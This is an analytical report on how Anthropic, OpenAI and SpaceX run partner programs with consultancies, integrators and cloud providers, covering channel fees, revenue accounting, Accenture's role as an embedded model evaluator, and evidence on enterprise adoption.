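The evidence is stronger for some entries than for others. OpenAI's Colleen Kapase told CRN that McKinsey was among the advisory firms "getting deep with us", but she did not quite say it had joined. Capgemini's membership is inferred from Anthropic's July list of firms that pledged certifications, since only members' employees can take the exams. Among SpaceX's partners, EPAM and NTT Data are listed based on Kovar's reporting, and Booz Allen Hamilton, Galatiq and Apollo based on 凤凰网's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

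Some press coverage names the wrong Bain as a partner in SpaceX's program. A one-sentence Chinese newswire item, 东方财富网's *SpaceX SI发布官方Grok合作伙伴网络* (2026), names Bain Capital, an investment firm separate from Bain & Company, which SpaceXSI quotes in its own announcement. The two are especially easy to confuse because both invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company.

Apollo is an investment firm too, and it doesn't fit either branch of SpaceX's program well. It may want to bring Grok to companies it owns, although it also backs Ode, Anthropic's services venture.

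### Why a consultancy avoids exclusivity

Bain was in OpenAI's program by June, joined Anthropic's in August and was in SpaceX's by October. Bain & Company (2026) said in August that its work with Anthropic was part of a strategy of "partnering across the leading AI ecosystems", and that this strategy gives clients the best tools available.

Firms also have commercial reasons to work with several developers. Many clients choose a model before they hire an integrator, and an integrator that knows only Claude can't easily bid for a ChatGPT project. Shub Bhowmick, chief executive of the California integrator Tredence, told Haranas that customers ask for OpenAI's models. Tredence is also a partner of Google Cloud, Microsoft, Snowflake and Databricks, and it treats OpenAI's models as one part of the systems it designs.

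Other clients want help choosing a developer. A consultancy that works with several can offer them alternatives, but that doesn't make its advice neutral, because one developer may pay it more than the others.

A firm that partners with only one developer also risks that developer becoming a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both helped set up companies that compete with their partners for installation work, and software vendors face a similar risk with their products. In November, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Sheets, a possible rival to Microsoft Excel. *Anthropic IPO Caps A Breakout Year For Its Claude Partner Network* (Millward, 2026) notes that shares in software companies had fallen earlier in the year after Anthropic released plugins for particular industries. A software vendor that connects its product to several models is less exposed if one of the models' developers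 starts selling a competing product.

Large firms can join several programs more easily than small ones because certification takes up a smaller share of their staff. Anthropic's top tier requires 1,000 certified people, which is about 5% of Bain's 19,000 employees. A 50-person integrator must certify ten people, or 20% of its staff, to reach Anthropic's first full tier. If it also wants a high rank with OpenAI, it must either train more people or ask the same ten to keep up with two sets of products.

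Certification is a heavier burden for Bain if it relies on its specialists. It has about 1,500 experts in AI, data and engineering, so it would have to certify two-thirds of them to earn 1,000 certificates. Bain could instead certify ordinary consultants, since Anthropic's easiest exam is for non-technical staff.

Accenture had deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic before any of the partner programs existed. It announced them within days of each other in December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Both deals covered financial services, life sciences, health and the public sector, so Accenture hadn't divided its clients between the two developers by industry.

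Anthropic (2025) announced a separate unit at Accenture for its Anthropic work, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and called Anthropic one of Accenture's "select strategic partners". A unit like this gives a developer people who concentrate on its product, while the firm remains free to sell a rival's.

### What a developer gains from a partner that also sells its rivals

A developer that demanded exclusivity would probably lose many of the largest firms and their access to clients. Bain says it has worked with more than two-thirds of the Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue. If Anthropic had required Bain to drop OpenAI, Bain would have had to risk its work with every client that uses ChatGPT. Bain might well have refused, and its consultants would then have had little reason to mention Claude.

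Partners are often also large customers. Bain has given Claude to all its employees. According to Anthropic, more than 7,000 were using it within a few weeks during the pilot, and over two-thirds of pilot participants took up Claude's Excel add-in. Those figures show quick early adoption but don't measure how many people were still using Claude months later. Accenture agreed to use ChatGPT Enterprise internally as part of its OpenAI deal.

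Integrators can switch a client from one developer's model to another's, so a developer could lose clients it already has to a rival. SpaceX probably has the most to gain from this, because it entered the market last and many of the companies it wants as clients already use Claude or ChatGPT.

However, the developer pays to train people who can use much of what they learn on a rival's projects, since knowing how to test an agent or limit its access to records is useful with any model. Developers can't easily prevent this, but they can compete for a partner's attention with funding, customer introductions and a higher rank.

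It can also be hard to tell which developer deserves credit for a result. Bain says it has raised productivity by 30% to 50% for clients with large, poorly documented old programs, compared with typical gains of 15% or less. In its statement, Bain gave this as an example of what its work across several AI developers achieves, while Anthropic used the same figure to illustrate what Claude and Bain can do together. Neither company named the clients or explained how Bain measured productivity, so the figure is weak evidence for Claude in particular.

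Bain describes the three partnerships in much the same way, promising each time to combine the developer's technology with its own expertise in transforming businesses. The SpaceX statement emphasizes software development more, but a client would learn little from any of the three about when Bain recommends Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. The client would learn more by asking Bain directly, and by requesting examples of projects in which it advised against each model.

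### Caylent and Eliza, which concentrated on one developer

Caylent, an integrator in Irvine, California, set up a unit called Anthropic Consulting and Engineering to increase sales of its Claude work. Caylent's chief executive, Val Henderson, told Haranas that Anthropic now introduces the firm to more customers, in a year when Caylent went from about 100 Anthropic certifications to more than 1,300.

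Caylent's 1,300 certifications would mean about 1,150 certified people if its staff hold as many each as the average person certified by Anthropic did in August. That would be enough certified staff for the top tier, which also requires 100 customers using Claude in production. Henderson didn't say how many customers Caylent has or how many introductions it receives, so it isn't clear what Caylent has gained from its investment in certifications.

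Caylent's partnership with AWS makes its bet on Claude less risky. AWS sells models from several developers, and if Caylent's clients turned away from Claude, the company could keep working on their cloud systems while it retrained its engineers.

Eliza has fewer alternatives because it builds only on OpenAI's technology. "We really went big on them," Eliza's chief executive, Stephen Garden, told Haranas in November.

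Eliza reports signing roughly 50 clients over the whole year, which is encouraging for a specialist firm. But OpenAI's program opened only in July, so Eliza may have signed some of them without the program's help. Garden also didn't give the size of the contracts, and small trials would be worth far less than company-wide installations.

Eliza gets unusual access to OpenAI. Garden said that its engineers had just attended a boot camp with OpenAI on forward deployed engineering, and that another team had been at a health care event for partners the week before. He used to run Onica, another integrator, and compared OpenAI's pace favorably with AWS's, which he had thought of as "a freight train of activity". OpenAI described its headquarters training as a benefit for Elite partners, but Eliza is only an Advanced partner, so either the boot camp is a different program or OpenAI makes exceptions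 for firms it works with closely.

Both firms get help finding customers in return for concentrating on one developer. A small integrator has few salespeople, so an introduction from OpenAI or Anthropic may be worth more to it than a grant. But the developer decides who gets the introductions. If OpenAI began sending its best prospects to its own deployment company, Eliza would have fewer alternatives than a firm that also installs Claude.

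### PwC's two teams

PwC has built teams for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Patrick Pugh, who leads its alliances worldwide, told Millward that it has "tremendous go-to-market relationships with both". PwC tries to stand out from the many other firms in Anthropic's network through its industry knowledge, forward deployed engineers and experience changing how large companies work.

Separate teams let engineers learn one set of products well, but they also create rivalry within the firm, because the Claude and OpenAI teams each gain when a client picks their own products. The advice is more likely to be neutral if the person who recommends a model belongs to neither team and earns the same whichever one the client chooses.

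Pugh wants the work to be so seamless that clients are "not quite sure who is a PwC professional" and who comes from the developer. That may make a project run more smoothly, but it's a poor arrangement for a client still choosing a model. An Anthropic employee is likely to favor Claude, and the client can allow for that only if it knows who employs its adviser. A client should ask for a list of everyone on the project and their employers before discussing which model to buy.

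Trace3 shows another way a partner can serve both its clients and the developer. Kevin Rogers, who runs its data strategy practice, told Millward that the firm helps clients control their spending on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for usage. This could reduce Anthropic's income from each task. But Rogers suggested that clients who budget better may also move money to Claude from other software, in which case Anthropic could still earn more overall.

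### Phalanx and the customers who want someone else

Kelly Yeh's firm, Phalanx Technology Group, mainly sells Microsoft products and had not joined SpaceX's program by late October. Yeh told Kovar that he expects to recommend Microsoft's Copilot assistant to many of his clients, but still wants to try every major model "until the winners start to winnow out".

Yeh sees an opening for Grok among customers who don't want to do business with Anthropic, Microsoft or Google. He considers ChatGPT "already saturated", probably meaning that too many firms already sell it. As an early member of a newer program, Phalanx would face fewer competitors.

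Yeh didn't explain why these customers would avoid the other companies or say that any client had asked for Grok, so the opening he sees is a prediction. Some customers may have similar objections to SpaceX. Yeh is also interested because of Elon Musk's business record, which is some evidence that SpaceX will last but little evidence that Grok suits his clients.

Yeh's main reservation is the risk of data leaks. Phalanx has already built large data stores for a couple of clients and connected AI to them. Its business includes security, so the trust lost in a leak could outweigh what a Grok project would earn. Yeh can limit the risk by testing Grok on invented records before connecting it to a client's real data.

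### Accenture as both partner and evaluator

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would also evaluate its models. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, or whether they behave as their developers intend.

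The embedded evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. An outside tester who receives only a finished model can't do most of this. The evaluators can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. The $2 billion in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of the two companies' expected minimum investments.

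Accenture has several reasons to want Claude to do well. It has a business group devoted to Claude, is training 30,000 people to work with it, and is Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A damaging finding by Faculty could make Claude harder for Accenture's consultants to sell. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly.

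Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem when it announced the agreement. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, but that neither exists yet. Several developers would pay into a pooled fund and someone else would choose the evaluators, so a critical evaluator would have less reason to fear losing its next contract.

In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be expert in assessing advanced models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably survive without Anthropic's money, since it has many other clients and also sells OpenAI's products, so by that test it is financially independent. It looks less independent if the test is whether it would lose business by publishing bad news about Claude.

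Using several evaluators offers some protection. Anthropic has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. If Accenture missed or played down a serious problem, METR might find it. This is more likely when the evaluators examine the same models and decisions.

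In September there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they must report it. Accenture could strengthen its independence by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of Claude sales, not tying their pay to Claude revenue, and publishing their findings without Anthropic's approval. It is unclear whether the agreement requires any of these measures.

Accenture's consultants help OpenAI win customers, which creates a different risk. Anthropic says it gives evaluators information that it can't publish, including commercially sensitive details of its computing and training. It therefore needs a firm barrier between Faculty's evaluators and the rest of Accenture, both to protect its secrets from a competitor and to keep its evaluator from becoming part of its own sales effort.

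Stanciuc's report the day after the announcement focused on the conflict of interest. It is unclear whether safety researchers or regulators have formally objected to Accenture's role. Anthropic has conceded the critics' main point about payment.

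## Sales through cloud providers and the fees paid to channel partners

Consultancies and integrators mostly help customers use a model they bought from another company. Cloud providers often sell Anthropic's models. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces owned by Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The three companies sold about $7.8 billion of Claude in the first half of 2026.

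### How a cloud provider sells another company's model

Amazon sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. A customer's software sends requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon measures the usage, bills the customer and keeps a share of the payment.

When a cloud provider sells Claude, Anthropic sets the price and has to deliver the service, as 龙 reported from the draft of Anthropic's share prospectus. Anthropic also pays for the computing. Its computing expenses include the cost of "serving customer workloads through partner channels", according to the final filing, quoted by Haranas. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so either company can earn money twice from the same request, by selling Claude and by running it.

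Cloud providers have some control over Anthropic's cash because they collect payments from customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even when it has its own contract with the customer.

Cloud providers' share of Anthropic's sales rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 but has almost stopped growing since. It was 48% in early 2026, and that figure includes Microsoft, which the 2025 figure leaves out. Anthropic's direct sales are therefore growing about as fast as its sales through cloud providers.

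### Which company counts the money as revenue

Unlike Anthropic, which counts the customer's full payment as revenue, OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). With a $100 sale and a cloud provider that keeps $16, the two methods give these results:

| | Full amount (Anthropic) | Own share only (OpenAI, for some sales) |
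|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Expense for the cloud provider's share | $16 | None |
| Left for the developer | $84 | $84 |

The choice depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale or an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the principal is the company that controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. McKenna added that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

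OpenAI has reportedly told investors and staff that Anthropic's accounting method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards. The method makes Anthropic look larger in a comparison of revenue, but it doesn't change how much money either company keeps.

### Where customers can buy each model

Claude is available on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to *Anthropic*, by the research site Sacra. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, and Bedrock now offers them along with Codex. Brian Kane's team handles OpenAI's sales with Google Cloud.

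Microsoft and Oracle both began offering Grok models on their clouds in 2025, when xAI was still a separate company. Anthropic buys computing from SpaceX under an agreement worth up to $84.5 billion, according to the headline of another report by 龙. SpaceX can therefore profit from Claude's growth even when it loses a Grok sale. It can also run Grok in its own data centers, but most companies keep their records elsewhere and will often want a model hosted near those records.

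The choice of cloud can matter a lot to partners such as Justin Copie's company, Innovative Solutions, which ranks high in AWS's partner program. "We are absolutely all in on AWS, but we are model-agnostic", Copie told CRN in July. He said he asks which model is best for a particular use, and that in some cases OpenAI's models reason better than Claude or Meta's Llama.

Yet he was considering OpenAI's partner program "because of what they're doing with AWS". OpenAI's models could reason before they became available on Amazon's Bedrock, so their quality alone had not won him over. Bedrock made them practical for a firm whose engineers and clients already work on Amazon's cloud. Such a client might have to move data between clouds to use a GPT model hosted elsewhere.

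Although Copie is model-agnostic, its clients can choose freely only among the models on AWS. A model that isn't there has to be much better to justify the extra work. A client that hires an integrator committed to one cloud should ask which models that commitment rules out.

Copie is only one executive, and he sells AWS services, so he has a reason to praise Amazon's offerings. But he plans to move customers' OpenAI work from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's, which suggests that his praise is sincere. He also told Haranas that OpenAI wants partners to learn its technology as it runs on particular clouds. If many integrators work as he does, a developer that stays off a major cloud loses the recommendations of firms committed to that cloud. This helps explain why developers are willing to pay cloud providers a share of each sale.

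### What Anthropic pays its channel partners

Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, ahead of selling shares on Nasdaq. The company reported $3.17 billion in sales, marketing and partnership expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $120 million a year earlier, and attributed most of the rise to "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners".

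In the sentence Haranas quotes, the $2.7 billion is the increase in Anthropic's spending on channel partners, although it appears as the total in CRN's headline and the opening of his article. The whole category cost only $120 million a year earlier, so Anthropic paid between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion in fees.

The article also overstates the rise in the whole category, giving it as $3.2 billion when the increase from $120 million to $3.17 billion is $3.05 billion. Its summary mistakenly gives the whole category's growth of 2,540% as the growth in channel fees.

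The fees have probably grown since. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. If the cloud providers' share of sales and the fee rate stayed the same, Anthropic paid about $2.8 billion in fees that quarter, as much as in the previous six months.

### Who received the fees

Anthropic doesn't name the channel partners in the sentences Haranas quotes about the fees. Readers of his article might think they are consultancies and integrators, because he describes Anthropic's network of integrators at length and cautions that the $3.17 billion excludes spending on cloud providers such as Amazon and Google.

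Haranas supports that caution with the $8.95 billion that Anthropic reported for computing and infrastructure, which includes what it pays cloud providers as their customer. The providers' share of Claude sales is a separate expense. 龙, citing Reuters, placed the distribution fees paid to Amazon and Google under sales, marketing and partnerships. Before the public filing, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* likewise described the shares kept by AWS, Microsoft and Google as sales and marketing costs.

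The 2025 figures also suggest that most of Anthropic's channel fees went to cloud providers. The fees rose by $341 million that year. The whole expense category that includes them cost $43 million in 2024, so the fees totaled between $341 million and $384 million in 2025. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google received about $351 million. If that calculation is right, they received at least 91% of the fees. But Reuters may have assumed that all the fees went to Amazon and Google, in which case its figure is little evidence that they did.

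The fees then grew much faster than the sales they might be for:

| Period | Sales through clouds | Channel fees | Fees per dollar of cloud sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2.16 billion | About $351 million | 16 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $7.8 billion | $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion | About 35 cents |

At the 2025 rate, cloud providers would have received only about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Either their share rose sharply, or other parties received roughly $1.4 billion.

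A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that subtracting the cloud providers' share would reduce the company's revenue by an estimated 6% to 10%. That would be $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, leaving more than $1 billion in fees for other firms, which supports the second explanation. However, the source may have been using older numbers, because the range also fits 2025, when the fees in Reuters' calculation were about 8% of revenue.

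Consultancies and integrators are unlikely to have received the missing $1.4 billion. Split evenly, it would be about $350,000 for each of the 4,000 organizations with certified staff, many of which are small. The Claude Partner Network was less than four months old when the half-year ended. Membership does not include the right to resell Claude, so most members had no sales of their own to earn a margin on. Anthropic may have had older referral deals with a few large firms, but those deals would have had to be enormous to account for the missing money.

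A higher rate for the cloud providers is more plausible. Anthropic told investors that these expenses may vary with the terms of its distribution arrangements and with "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". The link to delivery costs would make sense if a cloud provider takes part of the profit on each sale instead of a fixed percentage of the price. If it took half of what remains after computing costs, it would get $16 of every $100 in sales when running the model costs $68, and $35 when the cost falls to $30.

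The half share and the costs in that example are invented, but Anthropic's costs did fall as a share of revenue, from 251% in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. New contracts or the addition of Microsoft could also have raised the average rate. Most of the fees therefore probably went to cloud providers, though the exact proportion is uncertain.

Channel fees were about 17% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If all of these fees were the cloud providers' shares, Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion in September would be about $54 billion by OpenAI's method, still well above the $40 billion that OpenAI expected to exceed.

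### The fees beside the $100 million program

In six months, Anthropic's channel fees grew by 27 times the $100 million it committed to the Claude Partner Network for the whole year. Its finances therefore depend much more on its terms with cloud providers than on the program's budget. For every cent per dollar that cloud providers took, Anthropic paid about $78 million in the first half of 2026, more than the $50 million budgeted for half a year of the program.

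Anthropic's payments to integrators are a poor measure of how much they matter to its sales. A commission is due automatically when a sale is made, but training and proofs of concept cost money before anyone knows whether a customer will buy. Integrators also earn most of their money from customers, so little of their part in a sale appears in Anthropic's accounts. For example, if an integrator persuades a hospital to use Claude and the hospital buys it through Google Cloud, Google collects the fee.

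At the higher rate of 35%, the cloud provider in the hypothetical bank sale from the start of this comparison would keep $350,000 of the bank's $1 million a year instead of $160,000. The AI developer would be left with $650,000 before paying for computing. It would then have much more reason to sell directly to a customer of that size, provided its own staff could win the contract for less than $350,000 a year.

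OpenAI's partner fees would be hard to compare with Anthropic's even if OpenAI published its full accounts. When OpenAI records only its own share of a sale, it doesn't count the partner's share as an expense, so its reported fees would look smaller than Anthropic's for the same sales. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its total selling costs would show little about what it pays others to sell Grok.

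### Sellers that are also suppliers, investors and rivals

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price, EconoTimes reported. Those would be Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS over ten years, and at least $269 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft together.

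These ties give Amazon good reasons to promote Claude. In one quarter of the first half of 2026, it recorded more income from its investment in Anthropic than from its advertising business, according to Rijo. It also earns a share of each Claude sale on its cloud and rent for the computing power.

But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI products. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that depending on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing. It also warned that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate computing and how hard they promote its products. Google, for example, could use what it learns from Claude's sales to decide where to discount Gemini. Sing Tao Daily reported that these relationships have drawn antitrust regulators' attention.

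Anthropic's greatest vulnerability is probably its need for computing capacity. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. A company that has to buy capacity at short notice is poorly placed to negotiate sales commissions with its suppliers.

Selling through three clouds gives Anthropic some protection, since it can direct new customers to another provider if one demands too much. It offers less protection with customers that already keep their data and software with one provider. If Amazon made Claude more expensive or harder to get, clients like Copie's could switch to an OpenAI model on Bedrock much more easily than they could leave AWS.

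## Evidence on enterprise adoption

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about twice as much from business customers as OpenAI did. SpaceX had far fewer business customers than either, though its share was growing quickly. Most of Anthropic's lead developed before its partner program could have had much effect, and little public evidence connects any of the three programs to sales.

### Business revenue and customers

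Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, much slower growth than in the spring, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion, about half of it from businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg.

The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026. If that share held, businesses paid Anthropic about $13.6 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting roughly $2.8 billion in channel fees, part of which OpenAI's accounting would exclude from revenue, leaves $10.8 billion, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. The gap in customers' spending on the two companies' models is probably smaller, because OpenAI records only about 20 cents of each dollar customers spend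 on its models through cloud partners, by Futurum Group's estimate.

OpenAI's business revenue doubled from the second quarter, so it supplied about three-quarters of the company's growth. These figures come from people familiar with what OpenAI told investors, so they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's filings. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

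According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company has 11,900 business customers that each bring it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Its customers include all of the Fortune 10 and the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, 2026). A bank can count as a customer whether one team or the whole company uses Claude.

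### Market share in payment data and buyer surveys

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly index of the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026).

The index is based on payments, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. But The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* pointed out that it leans heavily toward American companies and counts paying companies regardless of how much they spend. A design studio with one subscription counts as much as a company with thousands. The index probably also misses many customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider, because their payments go to Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

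The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now republishes Ramp's data. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of "all businesses" were paying for AI in September, but this figure covers only Ramp's customers and doesn't independently confirm Ramp's index.

Two investment firms have published estimates based on buyer surveys, and each found that the developer it had invested in was ahead. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated in its report *2026* (2026) that Anthropic received 55% of company spending on API access to models, up from 40% a year earlier, compared with 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers for the previous year's edition, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

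Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an OpenAI investor, polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reported that OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reported that the executives expected Anthropic's share would be 18% in 2026. Since they were forecasting 2026, their answers probably predate all three partner programs.

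| Measure | Sample | Who produced it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of businesses paying, October 2026 (Kharazian) | Ramp's customers, mostly American | Ramp | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Share of API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 495 American decision-makers in the previous edition | Anthropic investor | 55% | 31% |
| Share of companies using in production, before the programs (a16z) | 100 executives at very large companies | OpenAI investor | 44% | 78% |
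| Share of companies using, before the programs (a16z) | About 1,000 mid-sized and large companies | Yipit, a data firm | About 55% | About 85% |

Menlo's and a16z's results differ partly because the two investors measured different things. Menlo's API figure leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT's, and a16z surveyed much larger companies at an earlier date. Yipit's panel supports a16z's finding that OpenAI was ahead among larger companies at the time. Anthropic has since gained on OpenAI in Ramp's data and earns more from businesses overall, but OpenAI may still have more customers among the largest companies.

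### Grok's users and SpaceX's computing business

On SpaceX's October 20 earnings call, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said Grok Bot had reached 800,000 weekly paying users, double the number in September. Grok Bot is an agent that browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX launched it in August and that Shotwell called businesses its fastest-growing group of users. The 800,000 figure includes people who pay for themselves, so it doesn't show how many companies have adopted Grok.

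The Super Intelligence division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, largely from renting out computing capacity, after a $1.7 billion loss a year earlier. Its revenue nearly tripled from the second quarter to $7.56 billion. That figure includes revenue from Grok, the social network X and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, as Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

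*Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026) put the monthly rent at $1.25 billion for Anthropic, $920 million for Google and $150 million for the startup Reflection AI. At those rates, Anthropic's rent would be $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the division's third-quarter revenue, and the three companies' combined rent would be 92% of it. The actual share was probably lower, since some contracts may not have been running at full rates. But SpaceX very likely earned more from supplying Anthropic than from selling Grok.

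When Grok's partners bring in customers, SpaceX has to choose between using its computing capacity to serve them and renting it to Anthropic or Google. Elon Musk told analysts that he aims to split computing evenly between SpaceX's own products and tenants, but that Grok Bot might use most of it. In November he wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceX could therefore lose money if a partner brings in heavy users on a flat subscription. Charging companies by usage would reduce that risk.

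Musk also conceded in November that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months. Until then, an integrator selling Grok against Claude has to rely on price, convenience or its own work.

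SpaceX gained 2.2 percentage points in Ramp's index in October, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian expects a three-way race and calls SpaceX the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. Some of the increase may come from Cursor's existing customers, if Ramp began counting them under SpaceX after the purchase.

### Growth before and after the programs opened

Ramp's index measures adoption before and after each launch. The figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) and Kharazian's November update. The March and September figures are calculated from the April and October changes.

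| Month | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI | Program opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | Anthropic's, March 12 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| September 2026 | 43.7% | 40.6% | OpenAI's, July 15 |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | SpaceX's, October 22 |

Anthropic's program opened less than three weeks before the end of March, so it can't explain the rise to 19.5% in January. Anthropic gained an average of 3.3 points a month from October to March, and 1.7 from April to October. The index therefore shows no sign that the launch sped up growth. The program may still have kept growth from slowing further, since growth often slows as a product runs out of customers who are easy to win.

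The timing is less conclusive about partners themselves, because some, including Accenture, were working with Anthropic before the program existed.

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the launch, rising from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. The partner program could have contributed, but Anthropic didn't introduce its tiers until June. In the third quarter, the number of certified people multiplied, but revenue grew by $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Newly trained consultants need time to find clients and finish projects, so their effect may come later.

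OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter its partner program opened. The timing fits a partner effect better than it does for the other two programs, but 11 weeks is a short time for a partner to win a large client, install a system and generate much usage. OpenAI also released new models and changed its prices that quarter. In The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, a person familiar with the matter linked the revenue rebound to demand for OpenAI's newer models and enterprise products.

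SpaceX announced Grok Bot's 800,000 users two days before it opened its partner network, so the network's launch didn't bring in those users. The network was open for only the last ten days of October, too short a time to explain most of that month's gain in Ramp's index. Firms in the network's early-access phase may have brought in some customers.

### Evidence from partners' customers

The most direct test of how partner programs affect enterprise adoption would start with the share of sales that consultancies and integrators bring in, but none of the three developers appears to have published it. Anthropic reports how much it sells through cloud platforms, but that total doesn't show which cloud customers an integrator persuaded to buy.

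There seems to be no public comparison of how often trials lead to daily use with and without a partner. The a16z survey offers a rough baseline for large companies, of which 44% had Claude in production and just over 63% were using or testing it. About 70% of the companies that had started with Claude had therefore put it into production. They probably did so before Anthropic's program opened, though some may have had help from an integrator.

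Even a large difference between the two groups might not be due to the integrator. A company that pays an integrator $2 million has usually set aside a budget and put a manager in charge, so it would be more likely to succeed anyway. Anthropic could address this by randomly choosing which eligible customers get money for a proof of concept, then counting how many in each group still use Claude a year later. It already has some of the necessary records because it checks partners' production customers for its tiers.

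No outside party appears to have checked the good results reported for BBVA, Sphera and Bain's clients. Even if the results are accurate, they show that some projects went well but not how the customers would have done on their own.

### Other explanations for the growth

Model quality fits the timing of enterprise adoption better than partner programs do. Menlo Ventures reported that traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Partners couldn't have produced a change that fast. Menlo has a stake in this explanation because it invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. But an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also named a product, Claude Code, as the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5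 billion by February 2026, a month before Anthropic's partner program opened.

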